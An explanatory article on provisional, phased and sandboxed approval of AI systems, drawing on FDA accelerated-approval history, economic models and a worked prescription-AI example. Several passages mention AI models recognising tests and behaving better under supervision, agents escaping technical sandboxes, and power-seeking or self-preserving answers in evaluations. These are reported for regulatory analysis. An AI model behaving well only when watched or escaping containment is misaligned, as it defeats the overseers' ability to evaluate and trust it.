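# Graduated, Provisional and Sandboxed Approval of AI Systems

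## What lies between approving an AI system and prohibiting it?

Graduated, provisional and sandboxed approval let people use a new product before its maker has produced all the evidence full approval requires. Full approval is permission to market or operate a product without special limits on users, place or time. For example, a regulator can let a company sell a drug while it finishes the trials, or let a bank test a new service on a few hundred customers. Researchers and governments now propose or use similar arrangements for AI systems. Some proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time.

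The best-known examples of full approval are in American drug and aircraft law. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, describes a scheme in which a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until the firm has shown a regulator through experiments that the product is safe. The Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs this way after ground and flight tests, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs after clinical trials. The drug rules followed a disaster in 1937, when the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of a common strep drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison that killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug.

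### Who has to prove what

The 1938 law is an early case of affirmative safety, the principle that a developer must show a system is acceptably safe before proceeding, rather than regulators having to prove it dangerous. Suppose a company called Larkfield has an AI that renews prescriptions for people on long-term medicines, and nobody yet knows how often it makes harmful mistakes. If the health agency has the burden of proof, Larkfield can sell the system until the agency has gathered evidence of harm. If the burden is on Larkfield, it must gather evidence of safety before selling the system. The burden of proof determines what happens until the risks are known, which can take a long time for a new technology.

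"Acceptably safe" needs a threshold for risk. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set one for each major risk from advanced AI and that developers show they stay below it. Its illustrative threshold for AI-enabled biological weapons is a 1 in 100,000 chance. The approach comes from industries such as nuclear power, where the designer of an American reactor must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. *Taking control* (2023) calls more bluntly for a ban on AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer has affirmative evidence of safety.

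Developers can present such evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Six industries in the United Kingdom use safety cases, according to *Safety Cases* (2024). Larkfield's might include test results showing that the AI handles only low-risk drugs, recognises dangerous combinations and passes doubtful requests to a doctor. The method suits a product whose hazards engineers can list. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks, and that relying on one for a frontier model may create a false sense of safety.

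### Why a yes or a no fits badly

Some harms only show up in use. If Larkfield's AI makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 20,000, a trial on 500 patients will almost certainly miss it. Outside a trial, patients also forget to mention other medicines, photograph the wrong bottle, or learn which answers get them the refill. A regulator who must either approve or prohibit the system when the trial ends can refuse a system that may well be good, or expose everybody at once to whatever the trial missed.

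Drug regulators have faced this problem since the 1980s, when HIV patients demanded access to promising treatments before the trials were over. Eichler, Baird and colleagues (2015), in *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways*, explain why a single decision once made sense. Regulators had little power to monitor a drug or influence its use after licensing it, so they had good reason to demand strong evidence beforehand. As they gained that power, they had less reason to settle everything in one decision. Delay also harms patients, because each year that a useful treatment stays off the market, more of them pass the point where it could have helped.

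Eichler and colleagues also separate risk from uncertainty. In their view, the expected benefits must outweigh the expected risks under any licence, but the estimates can be less certain for an early one. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that early approval means lower standards, at least for a drug with some trial data. It is harder to apply to a frontier model, because there is no agreed estimate of the expected harm.

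AI systems make prediction harder in other ways. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, found that tests before release do not always predict real-world behaviour (CADE, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*). Some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to the review's press release (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*), which a drug can't do. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often evaluate their controls on short interactions, while the most severe harms can build up gradually.

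*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a single project to build human-level AI, recommends strict adherence to affirmative safety but concedes that watertight safety cases for very advanced models may be impossible before training. Some of the evidence needed to approve a step exists only after the step is taken. One response is to make the steps smaller. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that an affirmative safety regime could encourage developers to release models in phases, though people disagree about whether granting permission on partial evidence leaves the burden of proof with the developer.

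### What a permission can limit

An intermediate permission can restrict who may use an AI system, where, at what scale, with which functions, for how long, on what evidence, and with which later duties. A real agreement between Utah and Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions much as Larkfield's does, covers all seven. The terms below come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although its heading still includes the word "draft".

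| What the permission limits | Utah's terms for Doctronic |
|---|---|
| Who | Utah residents who verify their identity and already have a prescription |
| Where | Renewals go to pharmacists with a Utah licence |
| Scale | Doctors check every renewal before it goes out for the first 250 patients, check every renewal afterwards for the next 1,000, then sample 5–10% a month |
| Functions | Renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs on a fixed list; no controlled substances, new prescriptions or changes of treatment |
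| Duration | 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more |
| Evidence | A study of 500 urgent-care visits at the outset, then rates of agreement between the AI and doctors |
| Later duties | Monthly reports, reports of complaints and adverse outcomes, and a final report within 30 days of the end |

The evidence row is the weakest. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study, which compared the AI's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of clinicians. The treatment plans agreed in 99.2% of cases, but renewing an old prescription is a different task. Doctronic's proposal lists what the company will measure in each phase but doesn't name a score that the AI must reach before doctors check less. The pilot moves from one phase to the next based on the number of patients.

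Which limits matter most depends on the harm. A cap on patients works well for Larkfield, since each mistake hurts one person and fewer patients mean fewer mistakes. A cap on users would do much less for a frontier model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because one malicious user among a hundred may be enough to cause the harm. So the regulator has to consider who the users are and which functions they can reach. Limits on function also need continued monitoring, because a vendor can change software after a customer has accepted it. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that Michelle Mello, a health-policy scholar at Stanford, warned of this "scope creep" in the Utah pilot.

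A regulator can also change the terms of a pilot while it is running. In May 2026, Utah officials considered making the ongoing pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

The rules must also specify what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under default approval, an application is approved if the regulator misses the deadline. The 1938 drug law worked this way. *Certified Safe* recounts that the FDA had 60 days to refuse a drug, which Congress extended to 180 days in 1962. Expiry has the opposite effect, because the permission ends automatically unless the holder earns its renewal. Suspension (temporary removal of a permission) and withdrawal (permanent removal) both require someone to act, usually against a company that already has customers.

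### Four forms, and one invented system

*Provisional approval*, also called conditional approval, is permission that a regulator grants before the evidence is complete, on conditions that the holder must meet later. In drug law, the United States has accelerated approval, and the European Union and Japan have conditional approval. Suppose Larkfield shows that its AI agrees with doctors in nearly all test cases. Agreement is only a stand-in for whether patients stay well. The health agency lets Larkfield sell the system anyway and gives it two years to compare hospital admissions among its patients with admissions among patients whose doctors renew by hand. That comparison is the confirmatory study, which must show after provisional approval that the expected benefit or safety is real. It is one kind of post-market obligation, a duty to study, monitor or report that binds the developer after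 approval.

A *regulatory sandbox* is a supervised programme in which firms test a product for a limited time under adapted rules. Many sandboxes work through a waiver, which is permission for a named applicant to depart from a rule on stated conditions. Suppose the law lets only licensed clinicians renew prescriptions, and Larkfield applies to a state office for a waiver. The office lifts the rule for Larkfield alone, for one year and a short list of drugs, and reads the company's monthly reports. Lawmakers also learn from the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce says one purpose of its programme is to gather data before the state makes permanent changes to its law.

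"Sandbox" is also a computing term for an isolated environment that keeps a program away from other systems. The 2026 reports of AI agents escaping their sandboxes concern this technical kind. An escaped agent has broken through a software barrier and may never have been part of a regulator's programme. A company in a regulatory sandbox usually serves real customers, so any harm it does is real. The two kinds of sandbox can occur together, as when Doctronic had to keep its testing environments separate from the systems that patients used.

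*Limited-access release* means making a system available only to vetted users or organisations. Larkfield might offer its AI to twelve hospital pharmacies whose staff it has trained, and cut off any pharmacy that misuses it. This works only while Larkfield runs the model itself. If it released the model with open weights, meaning that anyone could download the parameters, it could no longer control who used the model.

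*Phased rollout* widens access or permitted uses in steps, each depending on results from the last. Larkfield could start with 300 patients and a doctor checking every renewal. If the error rate stayed below a figure fixed in advance, it could expand to 3,000 patients with checks afterwards, and only then add new drugs. In drug regulation, a version of this is called adaptive licensing. An early licence covers a small group of patients, and the regulator widens or narrows the group as data arrive. The steps must depend on results, because steps set by a calendar or a patient count only slow the product's release.

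The forms combine easily. Utah's agreement is a waiver inside a regulatory sandbox, and it loosens the doctors' checks in phases.

### Permission, exemption and restraint

Similar limits can have different legal force. A permission allows something the law otherwise prohibits for everyone, and the regulator normally has to be satisfied that it is safe first. An exemption lifts a rule that would otherwise apply, and does not require a finding that the product is safe. Utah's officials said their agreement with Doctronic "does not constitute an endorsement or approval" of the company's technology. The state's licensing division promised only not to enforce certain rules while the company kept to the terms.

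An exemption also applies only to rules that the body granting it has the authority to waive. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law allows AI programs to handle prescriptions. It adds that Utah waived its own requirements for Doctronic, while the FDA only signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

A developer can also restrict a release voluntarily, without any official being involved. It may start with a few customers even though it could lawfully sell to everyone, and from outside this can look exactly like a regulated limited-access release. Much of the risk management around frontier AI is voluntary in this way. Many companies have published their own safety frameworks, while only a limited number of jurisdictions have begun to formalise requirements, as CADE reports.

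These arrangements differ in what happens when they end. If the health agency withdraws a permission, Larkfield must stop selling. If the state ends a waiver, the old rule applies again and Larkfield needs a clinician for every renewal. But if Larkfield ends its own voluntary restraint, more people get the system, and no official has to agree.

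## When is a limited approval worth more than a yes or a no?

A limited approval delays a good system, exposes some people to a bad one and takes up officials' time. It is worth these drawbacks if the regulator can learn something from the trial that would change its final decision, and can still act on what it learns.

### Learning before an irreversible step

Economists worked out an early version of this idea for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when development is permanent and nobody yet knows what the land is worth untouched. An official who dams a valley this year can't act on learning next year that it was worth more undammed, but if she waits, she can still choose either. The OECD defines the "quasi-option value" of waiting as the value of the information gained by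 delaying an irreversible commitment. This value matters even to a risk-neutral official, who cares only about the average outcome.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the 1974 paper deals with information that arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. AI regulators can count on some information of this kind. While a health agency keeps Larkfield's prescription AI off the market, researchers invent better tests and other countries publish their experience. But nobody will find out how patients in the agency's own country confuse the system until some of them use it, so the agency cannot get that information by waiting.

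Competition authorities have a similar problem with mergers. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose effects on other people become clearer only after the activities start, when stopping them is already costly. They find conditions under which a regulator should promise never to reopen its decision. A small release is another option, because it gives the agency some of the information while most people remain unexposed.

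### A worked example

Suppose the agency thinks there is a 10% chance that Larkfield's AI is unsafe. At full scale, a safe system brings benefits of $10 million a year and an unsafe one costs $150 million a year. Full approval then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150, or −$6 million a year, while refusal has a value of zero. With only those two choices, the agency should refuse, even though the system is probably safe.

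Now suppose the agency allows a one-year release at 5% of full scale. The expected cost is 5% of $6 million, or $0.3 million. Assume that the trial exposes an unsafe system 80% of the time and never fails a safe one. Out of 1,000 systems like Larkfield's, 900 are safe and pass. Of the 100 unsafe ones, the trial catches 80 and lets 20 through. So 20 of the 920 systems with clean results are unsafe, or about 2.2%. At that level of risk, full approval is worth about $6.5 million a year. Because there is an 8% chance that the trial will end in refusal, the expected gain before it starts is $6 million for each later year, which is far more than the trial's expected cost of $0.3 million.

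Nearly all of this depends on the detection rate, meaning the chance that the trial exposes a system that really is unsafe.

| Detection rate | Risk left after a clean trial | Yearly value of full approval after a clean trial | Expected gain per later year, judged before the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% | −$3.1 million | none (the agency still refuses) |
| 40% | 6.25% | zero | none |
| 60% | 4.3% | +$3.2 million | $3 million |
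| 80% | 2.2% | +$6.5 million | $6 million |
| 95% | 0.6% | +$9.1 million | $8.25 million |

With these payoffs, the agency breaks even on full approval at a risk of 1 in 16, or 6.25%. A clean result from a trial with a 40% detection rate lowers the risk to exactly that level. If the detection rate is below 40%, a clean result no longer justifies full approval. The agency should then refuse full approval whatever the trial finds, so it has spent money and exposed patients on a trial that can't change its decision. It may also come under pressure to approve, since the public will hear only that the trial went well.

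The gain also shrinks if the agency can't undo the release. Suppose the trial exposes an unsafe system but the trial patients go on using it. That happens 8% of the time and costs $7.5 million a year, so the expected gain falls from $6 million to $5.4 million. If the system spreads until half of full-scale use would survive a recall, the expected gain falls to zero. If all of it would survive, as might happen when anyone can download and copy the model, the small release is as bad as full approval on the first day.

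### Who learns, and who decides

The agency in this example learns once and then decides. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a regulator that keeps learning after approval. A product is either good or bad for society. Tests before approval cost money but hurt nobody. After approval, information is free, but a bad product does harm until someone withdraws it. The best policy depends on how confident the regulator is that the product is good, and it sets three levels. The regulator gives up on an unapproved product below the lowest level, approves it above the highest, and withdraws an approved product when confidence falls to a level in between. So a product can stay on sale when the evidence for it is too weak to get a new product approved. The regulator requires stronger evidence for the new product because it can still test that one without exposing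 anyone.

The firm in this model earns the same whether its product is good or bad, so without regulation it would skip testing, sell the product at once and never withdraw it. Henry and colleagues compare making the firm pay for harm (liability), ordering withdrawals, and requiring approval in advance. The right mix depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If that benefit is small, liability is useful because it stops the firm from testing doubtful products for too long. If the benefit is large, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, liability discourages tests that society needs, and the regulator should lift it and approve earlier.

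This is a serious argument for provisional approval, but in the model, harm stops on the day a system is withdrawn. If an AI system has already helped someone make a weapon, the weapon will still exist after the system is withdrawn.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models harm that continues after people want to stop using a technology. Each sector of the model's economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and if it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capability. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so the best policy is to start adoption in the least dangerous sectors and expand it slowly at first, then faster.

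Acemoglu and Lensman give an illustration in which there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average. Half the sectors using the technology would then be stuck with it, with damages of one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous would still be about 8%. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. At 3.8% a year it should take almost 60, because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. These dates are not suitable for planning, and Acemoglu and Lensman themselves urge caution about their conclusions.

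They also show that a rule they call a regulatory sandbox can do better than no regulation. Under this rule, sectors where the technology would do little damage can adopt it freely, while the rest wait until a fixed date. No firm runs a supervised test, so the rule is closer to a rollout by sector than to a sandbox like Utah's.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the disaster at the same speed however many sectors adopt the technology. A small release therefore limits the damage but gives the agency no information it couldn't get by waiting. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) changes this assumption. If regulators learn about harms from real use, faster adoption can be better because it reveals the harms sooner. The argument for faster adoption is stronger when adoption is reversible.

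Larkfield's numbers show how much it matters whether the agency can withdraw a full approval. Suppose that one year at full scale always exposes an unsafe system. If the agency can then withdraw it completely, approving at once is worth $84 million over 11 years, without discounting, and running the trial first is worth only $2.7 million more. If the agency can never withdraw a full approval, approving at once loses $66 million, while running the trial first still gains $59.7 million. Limited approval is therefore most useful when the agency can undo the small release but not the full one.

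Developers may not run the right trials unless they are told to. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, explains why, using a model with one developer and two periods. The product benefits its buyers but may harm everyone, and a test on more users is more likely to produce information about the harm. The developer believes the risk is lower than the regulator thinks, and the regulator can't observe that belief. A developer worried about the harm would run a test, but on too many users, and might then release a product that the regulator would have withdrawn.

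Guerreiro and colleagues find that ordinary taxes fail here, including the tax equal to the harm that economists usually recommend for this sort of problem, and that a cap on users works better. If the tax comes after the harm, an optimistic developer expects to pay very little and goes ahead. A tax in advance would have to depend on what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are to pay less. With a cap, the regulator allows full release when uncertainty is low, but when it is high, the regulator limits the number of users in the first period, studies the results, and then either approves the product or orders its withdrawal. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, through which the AI company Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026, as evidence that firms sometimes restrict a release to learn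 about risks.

The two-stage policy needs a reversible first stage. If release is irreversible, the best policy in their model is a yes if the product's expected benefits exceed its expected harms, and a no otherwise.

A regulator that caps the number of users also has to decide when to raise the cap. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a regulator that is learning about a technology but doesn't know what private firms have learned. It recommends a quota that changes only when the regulator's own belief changes, so a developer's private confidence would not be enough to raise it. Under this rule, Utah could reduce doctors' checks only on the basis of what the state had learned from the patients so far.

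### What a clean trial proves

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that some number of users is enough to guarantee information. For rare harms, that number can be enormous.

Suppose an AI system fails in each session with probability *p*, independently of the other sessions. The chance of *n* sessions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. It drops to 5% when *np* is about 3, so after *n* sessions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. The bound means only that a system with a higher rate would fail at least once in *n* sessions at least 95% of the time.

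After a million sessions without a failure, the bound still allows three failures per million, or 3,000 in a billion. Deployed language models process billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Makers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty with test miles.

Larkfield's dangerous mistake, which affects one patient in 20,000, is common by comparison. A trial on 500 patients has only a 2.5% chance of including one case. To reach the 80% detection rate in the worked example, Larkfield would need about 32,000 patients, and someone would have to recognise the mistake when it happened. If the trial covers 5% of full scale, the full service would need 640,000 patients. A small state or a specialised product may never have enough users for a trial of that size.

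The sessions also have to be independent, and often they aren't. A million sessions from 1,000 patients who ask for the same refills every month contain much less information than a million from different people.

### Getting more out of each test

The 3/*n* bound uses only whether each session failed, but Jones and colleagues also use near misses. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000. A tester who asks once will probably see a refusal and record a pass, although the model will comply if asked often enough. Jones and colleagues instead measure each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. They can do this by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by reading off the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.

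Jones and colleagues then use the most dangerous queries in a small test to predict how bad the worst query will be in a larger set. Let *Q* be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. For large *n*, −log(−log *Q*) rises roughly linearly with log *n*. They fit that line to the ten most dangerous queries and extend it to the scale of deployment.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, using 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk, which is the more worrying error for a regulator, 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries did so 72% of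 the time. The method also gave useful forecasts of how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, though a model may act differently when it isn't given two options to choose from.

This improves on counting failures, and it suits phased rollout. A developer could use data from one phase to forecast the worst behaviour in a phase a hundred times larger, and the regulator could see the forecast before allowing the expansion. Jones and colleagues suggest similar forecasts for monitoring, to estimate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk.

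But a forecast within a factor of ten is still rough. If it puts the risk at 1 in 10,000, the true risk could be 1 in 1,000. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, and going from 90,000 queries to a billion is an increase of more than 10,000 times. They also assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries and that attackers would not adapt. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, so they didn't count other ways of giving the same help. Testers also have to decide in advance which behaviour to measure, so they can't use the method to discover a harm that nobody has thought of.

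### What a small trial misses

Some harms appear only at scale. Suppose Larkfield's AI slightly prefers 90-day refills to 30-day ones. Pharmacies hardly notice when it handles 5% of a country's renewals, but a common blood-pressure drug runs out when it handles all of them, even though every patient in the trial could have received a reasonable prescription. Political polarisation, a harm that Guerreiro and colleagues discuss, also affects people who never use the product, so a regulator that follows only the trial's users may miss it.

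Attackers may not take part in the trial. If Larkfield admits only vetted pharmacies, it keeps out most of the people who would try to trick the AI into supplying drugs for resale. An attacker who does get in and finds a weakness during a 300-patient pilot can make far more money by waiting to exploit it until the service covers the whole country. A developer can pay experts to attack the system during the trial, which helps, but they have less time and fewer ideas than all the people who will try later.

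Other harms take longer to appear than the trial lasts. If the AI keeps renewing a drug without the blood tests that should go with it, the kidney damage may show up years after a 12-month pilot has ended with excellent results. By then the AI may also be hard to withdraw. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

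The hardest case is a model that can tell a test from real use and behaves better when tested. A limited release to real patients has the advantage of being harder for such a model to recognise than a laboratory test, but a capable model might still notice if a doctor checks every renewal during the trial. If the model behaves well in every session, more sessions won't help, and the 3/*n* bound describes only its behaviour under supervision. In the worked example, suppose half of the unsafe systems behave well for as long as doctors are checking. A trial that would otherwise catch 80% of unsafe systems then catches 40%, and a clean result no longer gives the agency a reason to approve.

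## Are the conditions attached to early drug approvals enforced?

The health agency in the worked example always acts on what the trial finds. A real agency may hesitate, because many customers want to keep the product. The FDA has faced this problem since 1992, when it began approving some drugs on condition that companies prove their benefit later. Companies finish most of the required studies, though often late. The FDA has withdrawn some of the drugs that failed and given full approval to others without evidence that patients live longer or feel better.

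### How a drug gets early approval

The current rules for accelerated approval, the American version of provisional approval, are in the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*. For a cancer drug, they work roughly like this:

1. The drug treats a serious or life-threatening disease for which patients lack good alternatives.
2. The company shows that the drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. Tumour shrinkage, for example, stands in for longer life.
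3. The FDA decides that the surrogate is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit" and approves the drug. By that date it must also set the conditions for any confirmatory study it requires, such as a completion date.
4. The company sells the drug while it runs the confirmatory study.
5. If the study shows a benefit, the FDA converts the permission to full approval, which it calls regular approval. If the study fails, or the company doesn't pursue it diligently, the FDA may withdraw the permission.

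The company must still prove the drug's effect on the surrogate to the usual standard, but it remains uncertain whether improving the surrogate gives the patient a better life. In cancer that link is weak to moderate, according to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025). The early trials are also small. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA later converted to full approval. The trials behind them had a median of 143 patients, and more than two-thirds had no comparison group.

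The FDA does not have to take the last step. An accelerated approval has no end date, so if a study fails and the FDA does nothing, the company can keep selling the drug.

### Do companies finish the studies?

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 review by the US health department's inspector general, covered all 278 applications that the FDA's main drug centre had granted accelerated approval by the end of 2021. Confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four had trials between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the two big public insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with late trials.

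So about one application in eight had an overdue trial, which is better than the programme's reputation suggests. But a trial is overdue only once its deadline has passed, and deadlines can be long. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, a 2026 study of China and the United States, found that the FDA gave companies more than five years to complete 34.2% of the confirmatory trials studied.

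The inspector general also found that companies or the FDA had withdrawn 13% of all the applications. Half of those withdrawals came after January 2021, within about a year, though the programme was almost thirty years old. The FDA had begun a public review in 2021 of cancer drugs that remained on sale after disappointing trials, which suggests that enforcement depended heavily on whether officials chose to review the drugs.

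Tibau and colleagues followed 166 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. An indication is an approved use, and one drug can have several. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 61% to full approval, 18% had been withdrawn, and 20% were still pending. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8 years. These medians exclude the pending indications, so they understate how long the whole group will take.

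A company can also stop a confirmatory study before it shows whether the drug works. Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm received accelerated approval in 2021 because it cleared a protein from the brain. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*, Biogen later decided to give up the drug and shut down its confirmatory study, which had enrolled about 1,000 patients at more than 200 sites. The drug left the market without that study establishing whether it helped patients.

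Ordinary approvals that come with a post-market obligation can have the same problem. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes Tavneos, which the FDA approved in 2021 for a group of rare autoimmune diseases even though agency experts argued against it. The FDA required a safety study of 300 patients, but by autumn 2025 the company had enrolled 21. Liver damage was one of the harms the study was meant to measure, and the FDA meanwhile identified dozens of cases with a possible or probable link to the drug.

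### Does full approval mean that the drug works?

For many cancer drugs, it is not known whether the conditions attached to early approval are enforced. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 cancer indications that the FDA approved early between 2013 and 2017, so that each had at least five years of follow-up. They counted a benefit only if patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

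By that measure, 20 of the 46 indications showed a benefit, 19 did not, and the answer was still unknown for 7. The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 (63%) to full approval, so at least nine received it without having shown a benefit. Another 22% had been withdrawn.

The gap exists because the FDA often accepts one surrogate measure as confirmation of another. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), a report on the study from the American Association for Cancer Research, gives the evidence behind 48 conversions to full approval from 2013 to 2023. Longer survival supported 40% of them, progression-free survival (the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies) supported 44%, and tumour shrinkage supported 15%. In one case the FDA granted full approval after a negative trial.

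Confirming a drug's benefit without showing longer survival is sometimes defensible. A patient whose tumour doesn't grow for an extra year may well be better off even if she dies at the same age. In slow cancers, a survival trial can take many years, and the treatments patients receive afterwards make it harder to tell whether the drug extended survival. Cliff himself recommends putting more weight on quality of life in such cancers. But using tumour shrinkage for both the early approval and the confirmatory study is hard to defend, since the confirmatory study was supposed to find out whether shrinkage helps patients.

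Cliff points out that conversion also makes it harder for the FDA to get further trials finished on time and to withdraw the drug. A premature conversion can therefore do more damage than a late study, because it ends the company's obligation without establishing whether the drug benefits patients.

### Three withdrawals

If a study fails and the company won't give up the approval, the FDA has to withdraw it. Three cases show how long that can take.

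| Drug and use | Early approval | Disappointing results | FDA proposes withdrawal | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin, breast cancer | February 2008 | 2008–2009 | December 2010 | November 2011 |
| Makena, preterm birth | February 2011 | March 2019 | October 2020 | April 2023 |
| Pepaxto, multiple myeloma | February 2021 | mid-2021 | July 2023 | February 2024 |

In the first trial, Avastin delayed the progression of advanced breast cancer by about five and a half months, but women did not live significantly longer. In the next two trials the delay was only roughly one to three months, again without a survival gain. The drug could also cause serious bleeding, heart failure and holes in the gut. Its maker, Genentech, demanded a hearing and asked to keep the approval for one drug combination while it ran another trial. Patients who believed Avastin was keeping them alive testified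 in its favour. The FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, revoked the breast cancer approval eleven months after the agency proposed doing so. Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer, and Medicare said it would keep paying.

The FDA approved Makena, a weekly injection, because it reduced births before 37 weeks in a trial of 463 women. The confirmatory study had already started by then, but it took almost a decade to produce results. American doctors were using the drug as standard care, and few pregnant women would risk getting a placebo when they could get a prescription, so the company recruited most of the roughly 1,700 participants abroad, many of them in Russia and Ukraine. In the study, the drug neither reduced early births nor improved the babies' health.

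The company then argued that the women in the second trial had been at lower risk than typical American patients. An advisory panel voted 9–7 for withdrawal in 2019, and the FDA waited another year before proposing it. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* describes the two and a half years of petitions, appeals and extension requests that followed. The original review had taken 207 days, so removing Makena took more than four times as long as approving it. Meanwhile, doctors kept injecting pregnant women with a drug that had failed its main test. Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes, kept paying for the drug because it generally has to cover FDA-approved drugs.

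In the confirmatory trial of Pepaxto, a drug for a blood cancer, patients who took it lived a median of about 20 months, against 25 months for patients on an existing drug. The FDA issued a warning in July 2021, and the maker, Oncopeptides, stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States that October. Oncopeptides asked the FDA to withdraw the approval, then took back the request in January 2022. The dispute occupied officials for two more years, but it exposed few new patients in the United States because the drug was already off the market there.

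European regulators disagreed with the FDA on two of these drugs. They kept Avastin approved for breast cancer in combination with one chemotherapy drug, and they authorised Pepaxto for a narrower group of patients after the trial that led the FDA to remove it. Even when an approval requires withdrawal if a study fails, the regulator may still have to argue about what counts as failure.

### What Congress changed in 2022

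In December 2022, during the Makena dispute, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which changed when studies start, how companies report on them, and how the FDA withdraws an approval.

The FDA can now require a confirmatory study to be under way before it grants a drug early approval. Previously, it could only ask for this. According to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, FDA official Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay explained that if a drug met all the other criteria and the study wasn't done, "we couldn't say no".

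Requiring the confirmatory trial to start before approval is probably the most useful part of the reform. In Tibau and colleagues' data, drugs with a confirmatory trial already running took a median of 2.8 years to reach full approval, compared with 5.6 years for the rest. Some of that difference is the head start itself, and companies may start trials earlier for drugs they trust. But an early start also lets a company recruit patients before they can get the drug from their own doctor. Makena's study began before approval but still struggled to recruit once the drug was on sale. To get an answer, a regulator needs most of the patients enrolled before the drug goes on sale, which is a stronger condition than the trial having started.

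Companies seem to have responded to the reform. According to Pink Sheet, 10 of the 11 new drugs and biological products that received accelerated approval in 2023 had a confirmatory study under way. The exception was a vaccine for a tropical disease. The FDA has also begun to reject applications when the confirmatory study isn't far enough along. Still, the improvement is modest and the sample is small. In Tibau and colleagues' data, 79% of the cancer approvals that were later converted to regular approval had a trial running at the time of accelerated approval, mostly before the reform.

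Companies must also report progress, including enrolment, every 180 days instead of every year, and the FDA must publish the reports promptly. The U.S. Code's *Reports of postmarketing studies* also requires the FDA to publicly announce missed deadlines. If a company has no good excuse, the FDA can make it tell doctors which questions about the drug remain unanswered. With Tavneos, slow enrolment was visible long before any deadline, and frequent public reports should make such problems harder to ignore.

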